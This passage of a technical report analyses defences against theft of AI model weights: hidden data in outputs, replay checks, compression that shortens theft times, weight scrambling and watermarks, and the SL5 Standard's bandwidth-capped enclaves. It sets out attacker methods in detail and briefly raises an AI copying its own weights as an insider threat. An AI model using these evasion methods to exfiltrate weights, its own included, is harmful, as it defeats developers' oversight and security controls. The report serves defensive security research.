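A developer could instead make the model's calculations repeatable, so that any mismatch would be evidence of a fault or an attack. According to Cankaya, the American company Thinking Machines Lab wrote software whose results don't depend on how many requests a GPU handles at once, but the software reduced throughput by about 20 percent. A service with that loss would need 25 percent more GPUs to handle the same traffic. The Chinese developer DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for similar software in its V4 models.

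Cankaya's own method keeps the faster software and records the conditions under which it ran. Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the GPU type, software, number format and number of simultaneous requests were the same. Of these, only the number of requests changes while a service is running, so the server has to log one extra number at each step. The contents of the other requests did not affect the results. Some models stored in low-precision integer formats still gave varying results, because their software added partial sums in whatever order they arrived.

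The verifier might not need the same GPUs. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicted the exact results of four types of Nvidia GPU, although most of the tests covered single parts of a small model. An exact check would probably have to regenerate each answer token by token, because processing a finished answer in one pass is faster but rounds differently. The extra computation would be small if the verifier checked only one answer in 10,000.

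Another route is to calculate in whole numbers, which avoids rounding differences. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes such a system and suggests random spot checks of an untrusted server. It does not offer a security guarantee, which would need rules for choosing the samples, a way to tie the server to its intermediate results and a definition of what the attacker can do.

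### What the defender has to trust

Even with repeatable calculations, the log has to be complete and accurate. An intruder who can send an answer without logging it, or log a genuine answer in place of the one sent, will pass every check. The 2025 team suggested storing cryptographic fingerprints of the records in several independent systems, so that an intruder would have to alter all of them, and blocking any outgoing message that doesn't match an incoming request.

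The intruder must not be able to predict which answers the verification server will check, or they will hide the stolen data in answers that won't be checked. The verification server holds another copy of the weights, so it is also a target. It is easier to protect than the main service because it can run slowly on simple code and needs to send out little more than its verdicts, which allows an extremely tight outbound limit.

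The seed has to come from a machine that the intruder doesn't control. Otherwise the intruder could try seeds until the honest answer carried the right data, and replaying that answer wouldn't reveal the theft. Keeping the seed secret is harder, because the sampler normally runs on the server that the intruder has taken over. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues therefore planned for an intruder who knows the seed. In their tests, the accomplice needed token probabilities to recover the data. Some services return these with each answer, though Anthropic's interface doesn't, and providers can make the theft harder by withholding them.

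The tests also leave out speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. It makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. The 2025 team expected their method to extend to it, but some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give a thief more tokens to choose from. A developer who switched the technique off to make checking easier would lose the speedup.

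Replaying answers does not detect data hidden in the timing of messages or in the technical fields that accompany them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a gateway to remove these channels. It rewrites the free fields in each packet, re-times the traffic, and records a fingerprint of everything that passes. They intended it for rival states that want to verify an agreement on AI, and estimated that a demonstration gateway would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers.

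No limit of this kind protects small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief can extract a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,500 tokens, which is a few long answers. If the thief has already copied a backup of the weights encrypted with that key from somewhere else, they can then decrypt it.

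## How compressed weights shorten the time a theft takes

The theft times so far mostly assume a thief sends the weights in the form the developer uses to run the model. But a thief can compress the weights first, which damages the model, and repair the damage after the theft with some extra training. In the essay Redwood Research published, Greenblatt expected compression to help a thief by "some constant factor", and RAND told developers to allow for a factor of ten. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put the factor at 16 to 100. To keep the same delay, a developer would have to lower the cap by the same factor.

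### Why the file to steal can be smaller than the file in use

Lossless compression would save a thief little time. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, with one for the sign, eight for the rough size and seven for the finer digits. *Unweight* (Nikulin, 2026), a technical report from the internet company Cloudflare, notes that only the eight size bits can be compressed much, because they carry about 2.6 bits of information. Even perfect coding would therefore need about 10.6 bits per weight, a saving of about a third. On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the actual saving was 15 to 22 percent, according to Cloudflare's *Unweight* announcement.

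Lossy compression, which rounds the weights to coarser values, saves far more. Developers already use it to make models cheaper to run, but they need a format that chips can unpack quickly for every token, and any repair training usually has to keep the weights in that format. A thief has to unpack the file only once and can then train the model at full precision. The method that Brown and colleagues tested takes advantage of this:

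1. Inside the network, the thief cuts each layer's weights into short groups, sorts similar groups into clusters and keeps a "codebook" with one typical group for each cluster.
2. The thief replaces each group with the number of the closest codebook entry.
3. The thief subtracts the codebook version from the original and encodes the remainder in the same way, up to four times.
4. The thief adds a scaling factor for each group, chosen from another short list.
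5. After the theft, the thief rebuilds the weights and trains the model, first on ordinary text and then on instructions with answers.

With groups of eight weights and a codebook of 256 entries, for example, each round of encoding uses eight bits per group, or one bit per weight instead of 16. The codebook and scaling factors add a little to the total.

### The formula and its results for a text service

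Brown and colleagues calculated the theft time T in days for a model roughly like GPT-4:

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for a text service |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the weights in bits | 2.88 × 10^13, for 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits (3.6 terabytes) |
| c | Compression ratio of the weights | 1/32, or 1 without compression |
| E | Bits that the service sends each user per day | 240,000, for ten pages of text |
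| N | Customer accounts that the thief controls | 200,000 |
| s | Share of the output bits that can carry hidden data | 0.1 |

The thief in this scenario controls the server but has to hide the data in answers sent to accounts that the thief also controls. Brown and colleagues assumed 100 million daily users and guessed that the provider would notice if more than 0.2 percent of them were fake.

The thief receives 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 megabytes. At that rate, moving the full weights takes 6,000 days, more than 16 years. Compressing the weights 32-fold cuts this to 188 days.

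Brown and colleagues guessed that the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. The thief's chance of staying undetected for T days is then (1 − 0.001)^T, which is about 0.2 percent over the 6,000 days needed to steal the uncompressed weights and 83 percent over the 188 days needed for the compressed weights. If the daily chance of detection were 1 percent, the thief with the compressed weights would succeed only 15 percent of the time.

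The model leaves out two things that would help the defender, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A thief who sends more data should be easier to notice. Clustering the weights also takes computing power on the compromised servers, although the thief could work through the file in small chunks.

The value of s is probably too high for a well-defended service. It amounts to almost five hidden bits per word, but compression results for real chats suggest that a thief can hide only about two before the text looks unusual. At two bits per word, the theft would take 450 days instead of 188. The replay checks in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) would lower s further.

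### What the tests on smaller models found

Brown and colleagues compressed two of Alibaba's open Qwen2 models, repaired them with extra training and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many subjects where guessing scores 25 percent. They also measured log loss, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score | Log loss |
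|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 16 | None | 56.5 | 3.28 |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 | 3.33 |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 | 3.69 |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 | 4.27 |
| 7 billion parameters | 16 | None | 70.5 | 2.55 |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 | 2.81 |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 | 3.16 |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5 | 3.22 |

The claim of 16-fold compression without loss of performance comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, which is closer to 14-fold compression. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.6 points, but its log loss rose by 0.41, so it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that could only guess on MMLU, so the remaining ability came from the compressed weights.

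The 7-billion-parameter model did worse, losing 22 points on MMLU at 11 times compression, about half of its margin over guessing. Part of the difference may come from the repair training, which used 50 million tokens for this model and a billion for the smaller one. A billion tokens is about 0.01 percent of the text Qwen2 was trained on, so a serious thief could use far more. At 3 bits per parameter, AQLM, an existing method for running models cheaply, did about as well as the new one.

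Both measures can also miss a loss of reasoning ability, the damage that matters most in recent models. In *ThinkBit*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) compressed a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to about two bits. Whichever steps of their method they left out, the average score on seven standard question sets stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but the score on 500 mathematics problems fell from 43 to between 28 and 37. The small loss on MMLU in the table could therefore hide a larger loss in reasoning. Careful repair can limit that loss too. They shrank a 14-billion-parameter model about eight times, from 29.5 to 3.74 gigabytes, and it solved 94.8 percent of the problems, down from 97.5 percent.

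The most alarming figure is a 160-fold compression of Llama-3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, to 0.1 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to test the compressed model and measured only the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, which stayed very low.

That measure is weak evidence because it depends on the scale of the weights. If the weights are small numbers, as they tend to be in wider networks, the error looks small even when compression has destroyed most of the information. Information theory gives a rough check. If weights behaved like independent random numbers from a bell curve, a code with R bits per weight would leave a mean squared error of at least 2^(−2R) times their variance. At 0.1 bits per weight, that is 87 percent of the variance. Real weights have some structure that a code can exploit, but preserving a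 model at this size would take a great deal of it.

Brown and Mazeika claimed a compression factor of up to 16 in an earlier version of the work, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?* The later claim of 100 exceeds the compression of any file for which Brown and colleagues report an MMLU score. Even the factor of 32 in their theft times is slightly above the 28-fold reduction at which the smallest model lost eight points.

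### What is unknown about trillion-parameter models

Some researchers have compressed models of the size a thief would want. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *QMoE*, shrank a model with 1.6 trillion parameters from 3,142 to 158.6 gigabytes, or 0.8 bits per parameter. Its loss rose by 6.7 percent without further training, and compressing it took less than a day on a single GPU. A thief could plausibly hide that much computing in a large data centre.

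The model was SwitchTransformer, an early mixture-of-experts model trained to fill in missing words. After Frantar and Alistarh rounded its weights to three possible values, almost 90 percent of them were zero, which is why the file became so small. They cautioned that they could test only a few models, and nobody knows whether a current frontier model could be compressed as much.

In the more recent *GSQ*, Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues (2026) cut the expert weights of Kimi-K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, to 2 bits each. The model largely kept its performance but did worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This format was meant for running the model, so a thief who only has to unpack the weights once could probably compress them further. The file is larger than the 2-bit label suggests because other parts of the model keep higher precision. Sukthanker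 and Cameron found that popular "2-bit" versions of a 14-billion-parameter model take up 2.4 to 3.1 bits per parameter.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, since the error in the weights fell with size across the Pythia family. But every Pythia model trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones saw less text per parameter. According to *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), rounding the weights harms larger models less when the amount of training text is fixed, but it harms all models more as the text increases. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern. Frontier developers usually increase both model size and training text, which have opposite effects on how well the weights compress.

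The training schedule also affects how much damage compression does. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) reports that this damage rises abruptly when developers lower the learning rate near the end of a run, regardless of how much text the model has trained on. A developer could measure these effects on its own model by compressing it, repairing it and testing how much ability remains, but outsiders can't do this without the weights.

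### How low the cap has to be

Until a developer runs that test, it has to choose which result to plan for. The table applies the results to a trillion-parameter model, assuming the thief can use the whole link.

| Bits per parameter | File to steal | Time at 1 Mbit/s | Cap that makes the theft take 93 days | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 93 days | 1 Mbit/s | Ordinary format for running models |
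| 2 | 250 GB | 23 days | 250 kbit/s | Kimi-K2.5, expert weights only |
| 0.8 | 100 GB | 9 days | 100 kbit/s | SwitchTransformer |
| 0.5 | 63 GB | 6 days | 63 kbit/s | Assumption of Brown and colleagues, close to their smallest test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 28 hours | 12.5 kbit/s | Error in the weights of Llama-3-70B, with no test of its answers |

RAND's factor of ten corresponds to the row for 0.8 bits, so it already covers the best results on very large models. A cautious developer might plan for 0.5 bits. Under RAND's example limit for SL4, compression to that level would cut the time needed to steal a terabyte of weights from 20 years to 15 months. Under the SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, the theft would take about five and a half weeks, if the thief could get data past the people who review each export.

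If a thief can send only 63 gigabytes before someone cuts the link, compressing the weights to that size also lets them take a damaged copy of the whole model instead of a sixteenth of the uncompressed terabyte.

### Images, voice and video

Compression makes the file smaller. Brown and colleagues repeated the calculation for services that also send pictures, sound and video, which increase the permitted traffic. The total rate in the table is the daily average for 100 million users.

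| What each user receives per day | Bits per user | Total outbound rate | Theft of the full weights | Theft of weights shrunk 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.24 million | 0.28 Gbit/s | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 12 million | 14 Gbit/s | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 243 million | 281 Gbit/s | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 9.2 billion | 10.7 Tbit/s | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

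One image a day multiplies the traffic by 51, which helps the thief more than 32-fold compression does. Even without compression, the thief would finish within 118 days and have an 89 percent chance of staying undetected. The calculation assumes that a tenth of the bits in an image or a video can carry stolen data, as in text. Brown and colleagues thought the share might be higher, since small changes to pixels or sound are hard to notice, but they did not measure it.

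They suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the finished media. The language model then sends out only text, such as the words to speak or a description of a picture, and the media servers turn it into sound or images. At 150 words a minute, half an hour of speech is about 216,000 bits of text, roughly a thousandth of the size of the audio file. The cap on outbound data from the language model's servers can then stay close to the limit for a text service, while the media servers connect to customers at full speed.

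The media servers hold no copy of the language model, but they need the weights of the image or voice model, which a thief could copy out quickly because these servers have a looser outbound limit. Separating the servers also works less well if a single model produces speech or pictures directly. The developer could perhaps send the model's compact internal codes to an outside decoder, but those codes would still use more bandwidth than text.

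### Making the weights harder to steal in pieces

A developer could also change the weights to make compression less effective. Brown and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, with a penalty on correlations between the rows of each weight matrix. Less correlated rows look more random, so compressing them with a codebook is less effective. The weights became only 3 to 10 percent harder to compress. If that means a file 3 to 10 percent larger, the theft that took 188 days would take 193 to 206.

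Greenblatt proposed regularly reshuffling the weights to thwart a thief who copies the model piece by piece. Brown and colleagues tested a version that mixes the numbers in a transformer's attention layers, where only the product of two matrices affects the result. As a simplified example, suppose the two matrices are the single numbers 6 and 2, whose product is 12. The operator can change them to 3 and 4 without affecting the model. A thief who copied the 6 before the change and the 4 after it would get a product of 24 and a broken model.

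However, the thief can multiply the two numbers at every visit, get 12 each time and split it by a fixed rule, so that all the pieces fit. For real matrices, the rule is a standard decomposition of the product. This leaves some of the scrambling in place, which Brown and colleagues removed by inserting the stolen layer into a smaller model and training only the connections. This took a few dozen steps for one layer. Undoing the scrambling across the whole model at once was much harder, and they did not carry out the layer-by-layer attack on a complete model. Adding noise to the weights made the decomposition nearly 50 percent less accurate and lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent, but they expected a skilled thief to filter the noise out.

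Compression may offer the thief a simpler method. At 32 times compression, the example model shrinks to about 113 gigabytes. A thief who can keep a file of that size hidden inside the network can compress one version of the weights and send it out over months, whatever the operator does to the live copy.

Watermarks can help a developer trace a theft afterwards, though they don't slow it. Brown and colleagues made small changes to one layer of a model to hide a 128-bit message that records when and where the developer loaded that copy of the weights. Adding the message took a tenth of a second on one data-centre GPU, so an operator could give every server its own mark. They still recovered the full message after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens.

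They did not test the mark against a thief who tries to remove it, and the repair training in their attack used up to a billion tokens. Heavy compression before the theft might also erase such small changes. The developer also has to get hold of the stolen weights to read the mark, and a state running the model in secret would have no reason to allow that.

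## The SL5 Standard's hardware-limited weight enclaves

If thieves can compress a terabyte of weights to 100 gigabytes or less, a cap may have to be as low as a few kilobits per second to delay the theft for years. The cap also fails if an intruder can raise it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the weights on small isolated networks and using hardware to limit the data that leaves those networks.

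The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, developed the standard with about 100 security specialists from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of choosing to. It published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March 2026 and updated the online edition in June. The task force thanks senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in the draft, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

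The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Each control has a code and a general instruction, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration and to test for it at intervals they choose. An overlay leaves the instructions unchanged, fills in some of the blanks and adds guidance, so an organisation that already follows the catalogue only has to study the differences. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends the same approach until an AI-specific standard exists.

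Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, new chip features and staff vetting. Later versions are meant to add the ordinary controls.

### A network inside a network

The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and several years to spend. It first isolates the developer's most sensitive work on the "SL5 Network", which has no external connections. The network can span several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, but traffic between them must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers. Every site must follow construction rules based on those for US intelligence facilities.

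The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the "covered models", the models the developer has decided need SL5 protection. Each enclave must stay within a single physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices.

| Inside a weight enclave | In the wider SL5 Network |
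|---|---|
| Training, fine-tuning and running covered models | Less capable, lower-risk models |
| Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal calculations | Experiments that covered models design, run on confined machines |
| Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed | Quick prototypes, including code that has not passed full human review |

The standard's main use case is a developer whose models do much of its AI research. In that setting, an experiment might run as follows:

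1. A covered model in the enclave writes a plan for an experiment.
2. The plan crosses the slow outbound link into the wider network.
3. A weaker model there turns the plan into code and runs it on a confined machine.
4. The results go back into the enclave, which uses none of the outbound limit.

A thief who gets the weights through the slow link still has to get them out of the wider SL5 Network, for example through a hardware back door or an employee with a hidden drive. In Greenblatt's design, by contrast, the capped cable leads to a site that serves the public.

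### The outbound limit in control SC-7(10)

NIST's discussion of SC-7(10) suggests techniques such as watching for unusual traffic, checking for hidden messages and disconnecting unneeded network interfaces. The task force added guidance that calls for hardware that caps the data rate out of each weight enclave and would stop a theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". Under the guidance, developers should also count the traffic and look for hidden data, but the physical limit has to hold if those measures fail.

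The guidance assumes that the models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. Otherwise, it calls for other controls but does not specify them. The developer sets the limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take those attackers unacceptably long. Thiergart and colleagues give no number and list the threshold among their open questions.

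To find the limit, a developer divides the size of the smallest useful copy of the weights by the minimum time the theft should take. For a one-terabyte model, RAND's safety factor of ten gives a copy of 100 gigabytes. If the theft should take at least two years, the limit is about 12.7 kbit/s, which happens to equal RAND's SL4 example of 5 percent of the uncompressed weights a year. For ten years, the limit is about 2.5 kbit/s. A developer that expects its model to stay valuable for only a year could allow 25 kbit/s. Each limit applies to all the enclaves combined.

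### Saving bandwidth at the boundary

At 12.7 kbit/s, about 137 megabytes can leave in a day. To work within such a limit, the standard suggests that developers either move systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, or process the model's outputs there and send out only what is needed. Examples of the second approach include removing reasoning text from answers, combining results into totals and sending out high-level experiment plans for weaker models to carry out.

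Interpretability research may need to run inside the enclave because its raw data can be too large to send out. Suppose a model has 100 layers and produces 10,000 two-byte numbers at each layer for every token. Recording all of them for 1,000 tokens produces 2 gigabytes, which would take over two weeks to send at 12.7 kbit/s. If the analysis runs inside the enclave, only a chart or table of a few kilobytes might need to leave.

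Sending less text can save just as much. At OpenAI's reported spending, a researcher may use about 600 million tokens a day. If a tenth are output, 1,000 researchers receive 60 billion tokens a day. The table compares sending all of this text with sending each researcher 50,000 tokens of plans and summaries a day, which would take several hours to read. It assumes that the developer sets the cap just high enough for the traffic and that a thief can use the full cap.

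| What leaves the enclave for 1,000 researchers | Data per day | Required rate | Time to steal a 100 GB copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All output, as ordinary text | 240 GB | 22 Mbit/s | 10 hours |
| All output, compressed to 1.5 bits per token | 11 GB | 1 Mbit/s | 9 days |
| Plans and summaries, as ordinary text | 200 MB | 19 kbit/s | 16 months |
| Plans and summaries, compressed to 1.5 bits per token | 9 MB | 0.9 kbit/s | 29 years |

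The assumption that models are much larger than their outputs therefore holds only if most of the output stays inside the enclave. Compression alone would not be enough for a developer whose staff rely heavily on AI agents.

Each method has a drawback. Removing reasoning text takes little work, but any system that checks the reasoning for signs of danger must then run inside the enclave too. Moving more systems into the enclave puts more software next to the weights, although the standard calls for enclaves to contain as little software as possible. Sending out plans works only if the weaker models can carry them out, and a plan that fails may need several more exchanges.

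Plans may also reveal research ideas, which contain too little data for a cap to protect. RAND estimates that better algorithms increase effective computing power roughly threefold each year. The standard relies on isolating the wider network to protect these ideas.

### Slow links, one-way fibres and independent counters

The standard requires hardware limits but does not specify a device. The simplest option is a link that cannot carry data quickly. Old serial connections, which send one bit at a time, commonly run at 9,600 or 115,200 bits per second. But the attached computers normally set the speed, and many serial chips can run at a million bits per second or more, so an intruder who controlled both computers could speed up the line. A safe design needs a component between the computers that physically cannot pass a signal faster than the intended limit.

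An audio channel shows how physics can set the limit. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data reliably over a noisy channel:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency range the channel passes, in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If a filter passes 3,000 hertz and the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, C is about 30 kbit/s. Even with perfect software, an intruder could not exceed that rate without changing the filter or the signal strength.

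| Outbound link | Highest rate | Time for a 100 GB copy | Time for 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial line, fixed at 9,600 bit/s | 9.6 kbit/s | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| Audio channel in the example | 30 kbit/s | 10 months | 8.5 years |
| Serial line, fixed at 115,200 bit/s | 115 kbit/s | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| Early Ethernet | 10 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 9 days |

Even the slowest network cables in common use would thus be too fast for an enclave unless something else slowed them down.

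Data can still enter the enclave quickly through a data diode, a one-way optical link. One end of its fibre has a light source and the other has only a light sensor, so no command can make it carry data backwards. Commercial diodes can carry gigabits per second. However, the sender gets no confirmation that data arrived, so it has to send extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. NIST's catalogue lists one-way hardware among the ways to control information flow.

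At 12.7 kbit/s, an urgent 100-megabyte transfer takes more than 17 hours. A developer could cut this to about two hours by using a 115,200 bit/s line with an independent counter that switches off the transmitter after 137 megabytes in a day. The counter could read a copy of the signal from an optical splitter, as in Greenblatt's design, so that the computers in the enclave have no connection through which to reprogram it. If the counter failed, a thief would need 80 days for the 100-gigabyte copy instead of two years. Staff who compare the counter with a second one every week would probably notice the failure before then.

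### Why a hardware limit is easier to defend

A developer that relies on a software limit has to show that the operating system, the firewall, the administrators' accounts and the update process can all withstand an attacker. Each contains a lot of code or depends on many people, and a single unknown flaw may be enough to defeat the limit. A developer that relies on a slow link has to show that the link is slow and that no other route leads out. An engineer can test the link's speed by trying to send data faster.

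Proving that no other route exists is harder. A forgotten management port, a spare cable or a radio signal would bypass the cap, and someone could replace the slow component with a faster one. Much of the standard addresses such routes. It requires shielded racks for the machines that process covered models and bans wireless devices. It also calls for hardened conduits or alarms on cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure zone, even when the traffic is encrypted. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is in the zone.

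The cap also slows an intruder who gets weights out of an AI chip, because the weights still have to leave over the slow link. The standard calls for chips to decrypt weights only inside the chip, so that an intruder who controls the surrounding computer can't read them. Current chips don't fully provide this protection. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of it, and the commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to get the weights out of a chip.

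### What the enclaves cost

Developers cannot serve the public directly from an enclave, because the SL5 Network has no outside connections and no publicly accessible systems. They would have to sell access to other models, or run a copy of the covered model outside the enclave and lose the protection. Thiergart and colleagues expect this to matter less as models automate AI research, since more of the models' value will then come from work inside the company. That is plausible for an unreleased model, but much less so for a flagship model whose revenue funds the next one.

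For researchers, the biggest change is probably the ban on interactive coding environments, in which people write a few lines of code, look at the result and try again. To study the inside of a covered model, they would have to write the analysis elsewhere, have it tested and signed, run it in the enclave and wait for a summary. Every mistake could mean another round of approval. They could try the analysis on a weaker model first, but the result they want to explain may appear only in the stronger one.

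Information from outside also arrives more slowly. The inbound link may be fast, but all external data waits in a separate staging area while automated systems screen it for content designed to mislead or sabotage AI models. People review whatever those systems flag, or a sample of it. An AI agent that normally searches the web would have to work from material that had already passed this screening. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that no available method reliably detects malicious content from skilled attackers, so the screening does not guarantee safety.

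Large transfers between enclaves must be carried by hand on a drive. Sending a one-terabyte model over a 12.7 kbit/s link would take 20 years, while a courier could deliver it in an afternoon. The drive is then the easiest way around the cap, and its security depends on the encryption, the people who carry it and how the key is handled. Operations on weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must hold the highest clearance. But version 0.1 has no section for NIST's controls on storage media, which the authors presumably leave to the existing government baselines they plan to build on. Under RAND's stricter limit on storage devices leaving the room, the courier would need at least a hundred drives.

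The ban on network links between enclaves also affects training across several sites, which Thiergart and colleagues say may become infeasible.

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much these restrictions slow research. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, lists benchmarking researcher productivity on an isolated network as a project for new fellows. According to the page, the task force also plans to build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading developers. The prototype could provide the first measurements if the developers let researchers do ordinary work in it and publish the results.

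*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post, argues for testing secure ways of working early, so that engineers can complain about a clumsy version and go back to their usual methods while the security team improves it. If the company waits until security is urgent, it will have to force everyone to use whatever the team can build quickly. The six-month switch that the task force wants strengthens this argument because it leaves little time to discover that a common research task does not work in an enclave.

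Secure rooms may be less of a burden than secure networks. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* discusses using government-style secure rooms, the basis for the standard's secure zones, to give outside auditors access to models. The post says these rooms are less convenient than working from home but suggests they could easily be cost-effective in places with many AI researchers. It leaves the cost analysis for later.

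### Open questions and an objection

Besides the bandwidth threshold, Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building to separate it from its surroundings. They are also unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand attack by a leading state, even with two encryption devices. If none can, offices in other cities could not safely join the SL5 Network. Nor do they know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The cap's strength depends partly on that vetting, because staff who carry drives between enclaves or maintain the slow link could defeat it.

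The standard treats an AI system that copies its own weights as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to this threat. A covered model that writes plans and code for use outside the enclave could also cause harm through that legitimate output, without moving its weights.

On Hacker News, a sceptic argued that developers cannot win by locking down their weights, because attackers can always exploit a model indirectly by using it. A co-author of the standard, posting as luiscosio, replied that some of the work was moving away from assuming unrestricted access. The team was building prototype gateways that let people use a model only over very narrow serial, optical or audio channels. He presented them as a way to think about far more capable models, rather than as practical for today's.

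The objection is strong against a cap on a public service, because a rival can collect its answers and train an imitation. It is weaker against the SL5 Network, which outsiders cannot query, though an intruder inside the network could still collect whatever leaves the enclave. At 12.7 kbit/s that is about 34 million tokens of ordinary text a day, or 12 billion a year, which might be enough to teach another model some of the covered model's skills. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets that need protection, but they rely on the isolated network to provide it.

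### What US government guidance asks for

None of the US government guidance discussed here requires AI developers to cap outbound data. The closest is a July 2026 NIST draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which compares AI data centres with the supercomputers covered by NIST's existing security guidance. It notes in a single sentence that operators of some high-security AI data centres can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways in both directions. The draft presents this as an option, without suggesting a rate or requiring hardware enforcement.

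The same passage describes the machines that move data in and out of an AI data centre as gateways for rapid transfer that should not interrupt training or services. A tight cap would slow these transfers, so operators are unlikely to adopt one just because the draft allows it.

Guo and Tomlinson name model theft as a major threat, but their draft covers only the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to a related project. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the draft's main recommendations, including close monitoring of AI gateways, continuous checks on users and devices, and human approval for critical operations. The summary does not mention a cap on outbound data. According to the summary, the draft is voluntary for private companies, but NIST publications often end up in government contracts.

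NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. It is also developing its own SP 800-53 overlays for AI systems and published a concept paper on them in August 2025. Since the SL5 Standard uses the same format, NIST could adopt the standard's limit on weight enclaves with little rewriting, though it would first have to decide which data centres need a limit and how low it should be.

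## A training run behind a cap: gradients, weight updates and checkpoints

A training run moves data as large as the weights every few seconds, while a chatbot sends out only text, so the SL5 Standard's ban on network links between enclaves slows training far more than it slows a chatbot.

Consider a run that trains a trillion-parameter model for 90 days, at 16 bits per parameter. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the model reads 20 trillion tokens. At the usual estimate of six calculations per parameter per token, the run needs about 1.2 × 10^26 calculations. That takes 39,000 chips if each sustains 4 × 10^14 a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in practice. Suppose the developer splits the chips between two sites and joins them with a link capped at 100 Mbit/s. This is a loose cap, since a thief could use it to copy a terabyte in 22 hours. Five kinds of traffic would still be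 too large for it:

| Traffic | Size | How often | Time at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients between copies of the model | 2 TB | Every step, about 10 seconds | 44 hours |
| New weights for machines that generate reinforcement-learning data | 2 TB | Every reinforcement-learning step, from minutes to hours | 44 hours |
| Checkpoint with optimizer state | 12 TB | Minutes to hours | 11 days |
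| Full state for a site that rejoins after a failure | 12 TB | After each long failure | 11 days |
| Copy for a serving site, at 8 bits per parameter | 1 TB | Every release and every new site | 22 hours |

### Gradients

Developers train many copies of a model at once, each on its own group of chips. Each copy processes a different batch of text and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors. The copies average their gradients and apply the same update, so they stay identical. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB.

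Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated that DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, produces 1.342 TB of gradients per step, and considered ten seconds a reasonable step length. In the example run, sending one step's gradients through the cap takes 44 hours, 16,000 times as long as the step. At that rate, the 90-day run of about 780,000 steps would take nearly 4,000 years.

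The link would have to carry 1.6 Tbit/s to send 2 TB in ten seconds, which would also let a thief copy a terabyte in five seconds.

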